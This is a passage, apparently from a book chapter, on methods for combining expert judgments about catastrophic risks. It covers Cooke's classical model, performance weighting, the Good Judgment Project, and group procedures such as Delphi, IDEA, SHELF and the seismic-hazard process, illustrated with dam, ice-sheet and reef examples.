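The five dam experts' estimates did not show which expert was the most accurate. An analyst can learn more by asking them calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers she knows or will soon know. The best-known way to turn the results into weights for the experts' estimates is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and melting ice sheets. The Good Judgment Project, a research group that competed in a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence agency, instead scored thousands of volunteers on their forecasts about current events and put the best into teams together.

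### The classical model step by step

Suppose the analyst wants to know how much water an extreme flood would bring to the dam. She asks each hydrologist for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of that flow. She also asks for the same three percentiles on ten or more calibration questions, such as the peak flow at a gauge on a neighbouring river last spring. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) advise using the same format for both kinds of question and choosing calibration questions that call for judgment rather than memory.

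The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is calibrated, the true values should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how many actually fell in each and calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the observed share in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the observed shares move away from the expected ones. For a calibrated expert answering many unrelated questions, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would match the expected shares at least this badly by chance. Cooke now calls it "statistical accuracy", because engineers took "calibration" to mean that he was adjusting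 the experts' answers.

Here is the calculation for an expert who answered ten questions:

| Interval | Expected number | Observed number | Observed × ln(observed / expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 5.38 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 2 | −1.62 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 2 | −1.62 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 5.38 |

The last column adds up to about 7.5, and doubling it gives a statistic of 15.0, which has a p-value of about 0.002. Hanea and Nane use the same pattern as an example and put the p-value nearer 0.01, but their formula gives about 0.002. The expert's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values but contained only four, so the expert is badly overconfident.

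The score is too coarse for fine comparisons. With ten questions, no expert can match the expected numbers exactly. The best possible pattern (1, 4, 4, 1) scores 0.83. An expert with the pattern (1, 6, 2, 1) scores only 0.39, although her ranges contain just as many true values. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against giving much weight to differences between scores above 0.05. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with so few questions.

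The score can even penalise accuracy. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, describe an expert whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions. By convention, a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the interval below it, so the counts across her four intervals could be 1, 9, 0 and 0. She would then score about 0.003, hardly better than the overconfident expert. Such a case is unlikely, but it shows that the score measures how true values are spread across the intervals, not how close the best guesses are to them.

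An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, she finds the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. She then measures how far the expert's distribution differs from one spread evenly over that range:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

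where rᵢ is the share of the range that interval i covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. Width is not the only factor, however. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

The expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score, provided that her calibration score reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff, she gets no weight. For three invented experts, the weights would be:

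| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight without a cutoff | Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| B | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.468 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| C | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0 |

Expert C gets almost no weight, even though she gives the narrowest ranges and might persuade a listener who judges advisers by their confidence. Calibration largely determines the weights because calibration scores within a panel differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores usually differ by less than a factor of three. Information scores mainly separate experts who are about equally well calibrated, such as A and B.

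Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the cutoff makes the weights a proper scoring rule in the long run, so an expert who wants as much weight as possible does best by stating what she believes. The theory does not determine where to put the cutoff. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists three options: including everyone, setting a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or trying every possible cutoff and keeping the one whose pooled distribution scores best on the calibration questions. The last option, called optimisation, typically gives weight to only one or two experts.

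Finally, the analyst combines the experts' distributions for the flood by taking a weighted average of the probabilities they give to each possible flow, rather than of their percentiles. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments*", tested averaging percentiles with equal weights on 33 studies. The averaged distributions failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of them.

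The standard version of the model works only for quantities. Cooke proposed another version for yes-or-no events, but it requires many more calibration questions, and analysts have rarely used it. To apply the standard model to the chance that a dam will fail, an analyst has to ask experts about a quantity, such as the number of failures among 10,000 similar dams in a year.

### How performance weights compare with equal weights

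Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which fewer than a third of the experts passed the calibration test. Averaging can also cancel errors, so this result does not show that weighting by score improves the pooled estimate.

The answer to the real question is usually still unknown, so the analyst cannot check the pooled estimate against it. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the pooled distributions on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least that many wins would be about 1 in 1,000. When Colson and Cooke set and tested the weights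 on the same questions, performance weights won in 32 of the 33 studies, which shows how much such a test overstates the advantage of performance weights.

"Beat" here means a higher product of calibration and information. On new questions, performance weights gave about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but about double the information score, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. Performance weighting therefore had the higher product because its ranges were narrower, even though its calibration was worse. The wider range from equal weights might be safer for a decision that depends on the worst plausible flood.

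Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, added 16 later studies, for a total of 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the earlier count of 26 still held, they did better in all 16 of the new ones. The average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are close to 0.5, the average for a perfectly calibrated source.

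They also compared best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times the error from the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging whole distributions. Weighting by score contributed much less, and this comparison probably overstates its benefit, since the weights appear to be based on the same questions.

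Weighting cannot correct for a panel in which every expert is badly calibrated. When five experts assessed future antibiotic resistance in Spain, their combined estimates had a calibration score of about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights, according to Cooke's 2022 figures. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights in such cases, because performance weighting might give all the weight to an expert only slightly better calibrated than the rest.

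### The random expert hypothesis

With ten questions, an expert might score high by luck or low because she was tired. Under what Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis, all differences between experts arise this way. If this were true, it would not matter which expert gave which answer.

They tested it by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the panel's experts, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mixture of several people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the scores with those of the real experts. If a few people on a panel are consistently well calibrated, scrambling spreads their answers across the whole panel, and the high scores tend to disappear.

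If the hypothesis were true for every panel, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the scrambled averages in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which would have a probability of less than 1 in 10 trillion. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the hypothesis might still hold for about a fifth of the panels.

They also argue that this result refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That goes too far, because equal weights can work well even when some experts are consistently better. As the earlier comparison of two experts showed, their simple average can beat the better one alone, so an analyst who gave all the weight to the top scorer could do worse than one who averaged. The scrambling test is good evidence that skill persists from one calibration question to the next, but it does not show how much weight a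 skilled expert should get.

### Ice sheets and sea-level rise

Researchers have used the classical model on one slow catastrophe, the collapse of the polar ice sheets. Computer models of the ice are unreliable over long periods, and nobody has observed a collapse under present conditions. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports a 95th percentile of 7.5 metres for the ice sheets' contribution by 2200 under 5 °C of warming. Its 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions extends above 2 metres.

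The panel had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. In Cooke's 2022 figures, the pooled distribution had a calibration score of 0.13 with equal weights and 0.94 with performance weights. The information score also rose, from 0.55 to 0.93. But the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and the individual weights were very unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions. Only 8 of the 20 experts received weight in any of these calculations. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, so any one of those seven could have determined the whole projection, depending on which three questions the analyst left out.

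These weights come from the recalculations, not the published projections, and they are less stable because they were set with fewer questions. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the weighting method in general but do not validate the weights in any one study, which is a limitation for a government planning sea walls because it has to use one particular set.

According to Bamber and colleagues, allowing for links between the processes that melt the ice raised the estimates by about 15%. If the same warming can destabilise both West and East Antarctica, treating the two as independent makes a very large total rise look less likely than it is, and scoring the experts would not correct that mistake.

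### Disputes over the evidence

The statistician Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights would still outperform equal weights on questions that weren't used to calculate them. He left out one calibration question at a time, calculated the weights from the others and tested the pooled distribution on the omitted question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance.

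However, leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose that, of ten true values, two fall below an expert's 5th percentile, four between the 5th percentile and the median, three between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. Her calibration score is 0.31. Leaving out a question on which the true value fell below her 5th percentile raises her score on the other nine to 0.73, while leaving out one on which it fell between her median and 95th percentile lowers it to 0.20. She therefore gets far more weight on a question she got badly wrong than on one she handled well. Holding out 20% of the questions at a time makes the test less dependent on single answers, but some of the bias remains. The 26 wins out of 33 may therefore understate the advantage of performance weights.

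The evidence is also tilted towards the classical model because its inventor co-wrote the main validation studies, and those studies judge the pooled distributions by the model's own score. The model gets some support on a different measure from Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of older studies, cited by Colson and Cooke, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. But those predictions come from splitting the same few dozen studies in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

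Hemming and colleagues tested the model on 58 experts in eight groups, who had predicted 13 outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would bleach. Only 23 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05. The groups' median combined score was 0.14 when the researchers averaged percentiles and 0.41 when they averaged distributions with equal weights. Optimised weights improved it somewhat further. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can help, but nobody can be sure in advance that it will.

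They leave it to decision makers to judge whether the gain is worth the effort. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions. The analyst needs specialists to help write them, and those specialists then cannot serve on the panel. Cooke and colleagues reply that most of the work goes into defining the real questions clearly, which a careful analyst has to do anyway. They consider it harder to find analysts who know enough statistics to run the method and explain it to the people who commissioned the study.

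The most important objection for catastrophic risk is that calibration questions may not resemble the question of interest. Hanea and Nane rank the options as follows:

| | Answer not yet known to anyone | Answer already recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the real question | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

For example, analysts wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently infected. They had no data on that combination, so they asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane admit researchers do not yet know how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring subjects. Skill may not even carry over between tasks within one subject. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles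 for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related.

A good score is also weak evidence that an expert's argument is correct or that the expert judges the far tail well. The analyst tests only whether true values fall outside the expert's 5th to 95th percentile range, not how far outside.

### Keeping more than two experts

Optimised weights conflict with the advice to include every major perspective in a field. An analyst may recruit 20 people with different data and methods, and then give all the weight to one or two of them. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best-scoring pooled distribution was the same as the best single expert's. In an ice-sheet study from 2013, only two experts received weight.

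Cooke replies that the method does not reject experts with zero weight, because the weighted experts already cover what the others know. The analyst records everyone's reasoning, and every expert's answers help set the range of possible values. In the 2013 study, removing one zero-weight expert entirely reduced the pooled calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, but this shows only that the expert affected the range. The claim that zero-weight experts' knowledge is redundant rests on a handful of calibration questions, which may not reveal that one of them has separate evidence about the catastrophe itself.

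Experts who score well can still make correlated errors. Hanea and Nane describe a defence study in which three experts each scored 0.93, the best possible calibration score on 13 questions. Pooling the three gave a worse result than any of them alone. Removing one expert, whose medians had a correlation of 0.55 with another's, restored the score. The correlation is uncertain with only 13 questions, but the case shows why an analyst should check how the top scorers' answers are related before combining them.

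Whether it pays to drop experts depends on how much better the remaining ones are and how far all of them share errors. An analyst can use the formula behind the effective number of experts to compare the best few members of a panel of 20 with the whole panel. The table shows how large the selected experts' typical error can be, as a share of the panel's typical error, before averaging all 20 becomes the better choice:

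| Experts kept | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 72% |
| 2 | 32% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 94% |

If experts' errors are independent, a single expert must be more than four times as accurate as the rest to justify dropping the others. If the experts share much of their evidence, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a group of five need only be slightly more accurate than average to justify dropping the others. These figures assume that errors are unbiased and that the correlation is the same among the selected experts as in the whole panel. They also assume that the analyst has identified the best experts correctly, which is hardest when she keeps only one.

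*The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) proposes a compromise between relying on the best individual and averaging everyone. The analyst ranks people by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on a few recent questions, and takes a simple average of the estimates from about the top five. In simulations and 90 existing sets of judgments, this method worked well across a wide range of conditions, while the other two each did well in some settings and badly in others. In three further experiments, people disliked averaging a whole crowd but were willing to use a select one.

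A select crowd is less sensitive to luck than optimised weights, because misjudging one person's skill affects only a fifth of the average. It can still lack diversity, since all five may have learned the same model. An analyst could make this less likely by grouping the experts by their main source and taking the best scorer from each group. For the dam, this would keep one user of the flood model instead of three. Some groups may have no good scorer, however, so she would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a separate line of evidence.

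### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project had far more outcomes for measuring skill. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, held a tournament in which university groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which won the tournament. Its volunteers gave probabilities for about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. They could change their forecasts until a question closed, and the researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score. The forecasts that Baron and colleagues later extremized came from the tournament's first year.

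The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team, to measure the effect of each. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Team members could share information and question one another's reasoning, which helps accuracy but can make their errors more alike.

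After the first year, the project took the top 2% of forecasters, about 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. In the second year they increased their lead over the other forecasters, whereas their scores should have fallen back towards the average if their success had been mostly luck. Skill therefore persisted, though luck still mattered. According to Tetlock and Gardner, individual scores had a correlation of about 0.65 from one year to the next, and about 30% of superforecasters dropped out of the top 2% each year.

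The gain from the elite teams is harder to interpret than the gains from training and ordinary teams, because the researchers did not assign people to the elite teams at random. Superforecasters had shown skill beforehand, worked with other skilled people and put in more effort, and the comparison cannot fully separate these causes. This matters little to an organisation that only wants accurate forecasts, but one that hopes to turn its existing staff into superforecasters by putting them in teams should expect a smaller improvement than the elite teams showed.

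In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided the improvements in accuracy into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is variation in forecasts that tracks the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster gives 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday without learning anything new. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and about a quarter each from less bias and more information. Noise reduction played a large part in the effects of training, teamwork and selection alike.

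Replacing a single noisy adviser with a superforecaster can greatly improve an estimate, but a superforecaster may add less to a large panel because averaging already removes much of the individual noise. Selecting steadier forecasters will also not remove a bias that all the panel's members share.

Colson and Cooke regard the project as strong support for using performance to combine judgments, although its purpose and method were very different from the classical model's. Its forecasters were mostly generalists answering questions about current events, and each had far more outcomes to be scored on than the ten or so usually available for a panel of scientists. The project is therefore better evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but it does not directly show how to weight specialists who estimate a flood or the collapse of an ice sheet.

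Most of the project's forecasts were about events between one month and one year away. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than other forecasters were at 100 days. The tournament lasted only four years, so it could not test whether this advantage extends to risks decades away.

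## How group procedures protect independent judgment

The Good Judgment Project's teams benefited from sharing information, but discussion spreads mistakes as well as evidence. One of ten engineers assessing a dam might have found a leak, while another has relied on a faulty flood study. A meeting gives the others her evidence, but it may also give them his error. If the correlation between the engineers' errors rises from 0.1 to 0.5, their ten estimates become equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, down from 5.3. The meeting then makes their average less accurate unless it reduces each engineer's typical error by more than 41%. Formal group procedures try to let experts exchange evidence without copying one another's estimates.

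### Experiments on social influence

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with one another.

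When students could see other answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range.

The students did not become worse at estimating, however. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the estimates falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. The same would happen if three hydrologists estimated a flow at 100, 140 and 180, then moved to 130, 140 and 150 after talking. If the true flow were 100, their average would still be 40 too high, and their range would no longer include the true value. The narrower range would harm a decision maker who took it as a sign of accuracy.

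Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can also make a group's average estimate more accurate. Participants in groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar, first alone and then in two revisions. In 26 groups, participants saw the average answer of the people they were linked to before each revision. Thirteen of these groups were decentralised networks, in which everyone had four links. The other 13 were centralised networks, in which one randomly chosen person was linked to the other 39, who saw only that person's answers. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

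| Network | Error of the average before | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person on the side of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the initial answers. The average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours, the average would have stayed the same. It improved because people with large errors tended to revise more than people who were nearly right.

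In the centralised networks, the result depended on whether the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, which it was in 30 of 57 cases. If everyone moves halfway towards what they see, the central person's first estimate accounts for half of the group's average after one revision. For forty people with independent errors, that average is only about as accurate as the simple average of 3.9 independent estimates. The organisers could not have avoided this by putting a reliable person at the centre, because accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another. Accuracy may be more consistent among specialists answering questions in their own field.

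Whether decentralised or centralised influence works better can depend on how the initial estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralised groups did better when the initial estimates were roughly symmetrical. Centralised groups did better when a few estimates were far above the rest, because a few huge errors distort a simple average and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them.

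Experts' estimates of small risks are often skewed in this way, as the five dam experts' were. But an analyst can limit the influence of extreme answers by using the median, without giving one person more influence. In a real meeting, the most influential person is not chosen at random. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) compares informal discussion to a centralised network, because talkative or persuasive people gain influence. People can also gain influence by sounding certain, as the experiments on financial advisers showed.

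### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a committee without its social pressures. It usually works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every panel member the same questions, and each member answers privately and gives reasons.
2. The coordinator returns a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
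3. The members revise their answers or explain why they have not.
4. After two or more rounds, the coordinator pools the final answers, often by taking the median.

Anonymity is the main protection against a dominant member. A junior engineer can contradict a famous one without knowing it, and the famous engineer can change his mind without public embarrassment. Members also can't win an argument by talking longest.

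Members can still see where the majority is, and may move towards it because they are tired of defending an unusual answer. If the coordinator returns only numbers, the panel resembles the Zurich groups. A panel would also be much harder to mislead if it saw the median rather than the mean. When Lorenz and colleagues asked for Switzerland's population density, the mean of the first answers was 2,644 people per square kilometre and the median was 130, while the true figure was 184. Some students entered absurdly large numbers to see how far they could move the average.

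The coordinator can also distort the result by leaving out or shortening a minority's reasons. Anonymity can hide shared evidence, since three anonymous comments may all rely on the same study. The coordinator should ask for the original source of each important claim and pass it on with the comment. American intelligence analysts follow a similar rule, which requires them to cite the most original source they can.

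### IDEA and the four-step question

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds open discussion to two rounds of private estimates. It grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) describes the steps, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the protocol in models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

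In the first stage, members may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but not one another. The guide advises the organisers to hold back their own background data until the first round is over, so that members do not anchor on it. For a quantity, such as the peak flow of a flood, each member then answers four questions privately:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
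3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

When estimating the probability of a single event, members answer only the first three questions, because many would find it confusing to give a percentage confidence in another percentage. They give the extremes first to prevent anchoring, as in Morgan's interviews. In research the guide cites, experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level.

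The analyst then converts everyone's ranges to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. If L is the lowest value, B the best guess, U the highest value, C the expert's confidence and S the chosen level, the new limits are

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

For example, if a hydrologist gives a range of 80 to 150, with a best guess of 100 and 60% confidence, the formula converts it to a 90% range of 70 to 175. The formula is simple, but it can leave ranges too narrow. It makes this range 1.5 times as wide, whereas under a normal distribution a 90% range is almost twice as wide as a 60% range. Hemming and colleagues say that the choice of method makes little difference to the graphs or the discussion, and they invite experts to correct limits that misstate their beliefs. An expert who accepts the converted range without checking it may still be overconfident.

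In the discussion, the members see everyone's answers under codenames. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and clears up different readings of the question. The members do not have to agree, and each then gives a second private estimate. The analyst averages the lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. Bamber and colleagues found that a similar shortcut, averaging percentiles, often produced badly calibrated ranges. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge such evidence but keep averaging the values because it is fast and easy to explain.

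One panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. All but one member put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining member's answer raised the average to 10.16. After discussion, three members, including the outlier, revised their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. The median of the first answers was already no higher than 0.5, so using the median instead of the average would have removed most of the error even without discussion.

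Because members give their second estimates privately, nobody has to defy a dominant member in public. But a persuasive speaker can still change what people privately believe, and members may recognise one another's voices if they meet or talk by telephone. Comparing the two rounds shows whether everyone moved towards the same person's estimate, but not whether it was her evidence or her manner that swayed them.

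### The Sheffield method

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) at the University of Sheffield to produce a single probability distribution that the whole panel can accept. The experts first review a written summary of the evidence, then each privately gives a plausible range, a median and some further percentiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows the curves to the group and asks the experts to explain their differences.

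The group then tries to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. An expert can therefore keep their own opinion while accepting that the observer would take a colleague's argument seriously. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed judgments and points out what it implies, such as a 1% chance that the flood would overtop the dam. If the experts find an implication unreasonable, they adjust the curve.

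The private first judgments and the facilitator limit a dominant member's influence, but the final step gives one person more room to sway the result than Delphi or IDEA does, because the experts negotiate aloud. A stubborn expert can hold out until the others give in, and the facilitator can steer the result by proposing a compromise too early.

A single curve may hide disagreement. If half the panel thinks a dam's foundation is sound and puts the annual chance of failure near 1 in 10,000, while the other half thinks the foundation is cracked and says 1 in 10, a smooth curve centred near 1 in 300 represents neither view. The facilitator could instead ask for the probability that the foundation is cracked and for separate estimates in each case. Publishing the private first judgments beside the agreed curve would let readers see how much the experts had disagreed.

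### The seismic-hazard procedure

The committee of Budnitz and colleagues that examined the Livermore dispute was the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC. It thought that the main reason such studies disagreed was how they had used their experts, and it designed a procedure with four levels of effort:

| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team evaluates the published data and models |
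| 2 | The team also contacts the people who developed the models |
| 3 | The team brings these people together in workshops, where they present and challenge one another's models |
| 4 | Several experts or teams each build their own assessment, and a facilitator combines the results |

Regulators use the higher levels for facilities such as nuclear plants, where a mistake would be very costly and experts disagree about the science.

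The procedure separates roles that an ordinary panel mixes. A resource expert explains a set of data, and a proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator has to weigh all the models, including any she developed herself. The same person may serve in more than one role but has to say which one she is in. A seismologist can therefore argue hard for his own model at a workshop without automatically giving it a large weight. Peer reviewers follow the higher-level studies as they happen, so they can object before the results are final.

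The evaluators aim to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, which means the best-supported view, the bulk of reasonable opinion and the less likely possibilities. The original 1997 guidance referred to the views of the "informed technical community", meaning what experts in the field would think if they had all studied the same evidence and taken part in the process. Later guidance dropped the phrase, partly because readers could take it to mean an opinion poll.

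Evaluators can give a model 5% of the weight, or none if the evidence contradicts it, so this aim does not require them to weight weak views as heavily as strong ones, as critics worry it does. But a model with a small weight can still have a large effect on the mean. Suppose models with 95% of the weight estimate the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a model with the other 5% estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The weighted mean is then about 1 in 17,000, and the 5% model accounts for 84% of it.

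This is sensible if the model has a 5% chance of being right. But evaluators may be unable to tell 5% from 1%, and at 1% the mean would fall to about 1 in 50,000. An evaluator who wants to avoid a quarrel with a colleague may give the colleague's model a weight of a few per cent, and that weight could determine how strong a reactor building has to be.

PEGASOS, a study of Swiss nuclear plants in the early 2000s, led to a public dispute about the procedure. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of the plants, argued in 2005 that the method had accumulated experts' uncertainties into unrealistically high hazard estimates. Members of the project defended the method. Klügel's employer had an interest in a lower estimate, and the project's members had an interest in defending their work. The strength of the arguments depends on the evidence for each disputed model, not on how many experts wanted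 to include it.

At the first three levels, one team sets the weights, so the procedure can replace a dominant panel member with a dominant evaluator. The peer reviewers are the main protection against this, but they will miss an error they share with the team if both come from the same school of thought.

### Choosing the panel

These procedures can only draw on evidence that at least one panel member has. Hemming and colleagues report that age, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well, and that past performance on similar tasks is a better guide, but data on it are rarely available. They advise including anyone who understands the questions and actively seeking people of different ages, genders, cultures, training and specialisms, as proxies for differences in thinking. For source diversity, an analyst should also look for differences in data,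 models and employers, since ten people from ten countries may all use the same flood model.

For a disputed dam, the owner, the regulator, the towns downstream and an engineering society could each nominate experts. The analyst would then list the main methods of estimating floods and make sure the panel includes someone who understands each, as well as people who do not work for the owner. Nominators may choose loyal advocates, so each expert should disclose funding, employment and past public positions. Under the seismic-hazard procedure, a strong advocate could still present evidence as a proponent but would not set the weights.

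Refusals can bias a panel even if the invitations were balanced. If an analyst invites 15 experts who are worried about a risk and 15 who are not, and 80% of the first group but only 40% of the second accept, the panel will have 12 worried members and 6 others. The final report should therefore include the number of people in each group who declined and, where possible, their reasons.

Dropouts have a similar effect. The IDEA guide excludes people who leave after the first round from the final average, which makes sense if the discussion revealed that they had misunderstood the question. But if the dam expert who said 40% left because she felt outnumbered, the mean would fall from 9.3% to 1.65% without anyone changing their mind. An analyst can show the size of this effect by also calculating the average with the dropouts' first answers included.

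Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, and cite research in which groups gained little from having more than 6 to 12. A larger panel can cover more specialisms and withstand more dropouts, but it does not protect against shared errors. If the correlation between experts' errors were 0.5, the average estimate of 272 experts, the number on one Delphi panel about AI, would be slightly less accurate than the average of two independent experts.

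### What comparative tests show

Delphi has the longest record of comparative tests. In a review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individuals' separate estimates and 2 in which they were less accurate. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies and less accurate in 1. These counts do not show how large the gains were, and many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

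IDEA's developers tested it in the same intelligence forecasting tournament as the Good Judgment Project. According to their guide, adding a discussion stage to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), participants forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and both individual and group judgments improved between rounds. But every group had a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. Becker and colleagues' control groups suggest that reconsidering an answer helps only a little, but their participants had one minute per answer and could not look anything up.

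*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes another test, in which IDEA groups predicted whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They were right about 84% of 25 findings. That is a good result, but the test had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the procedure contributed. IDEA's developers ran most of its tests, so independent tests would be valuable.

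Many of the other protections are reasonable but have little or no direct evidence that they improve accuracy:

| Feature | Evidence that it improves estimates |
|---|---|
| Anonymous rounds with feedback | Better than ordinary discussion in most experiments |
| Discussion between private rounds | Better accuracy in tests by IDEA's developers |
| Letting experts choose their confidence level | Less overconfidence in the research behind the four-step question |
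| Agreeing on an impartial observer's view | Mostly expected |
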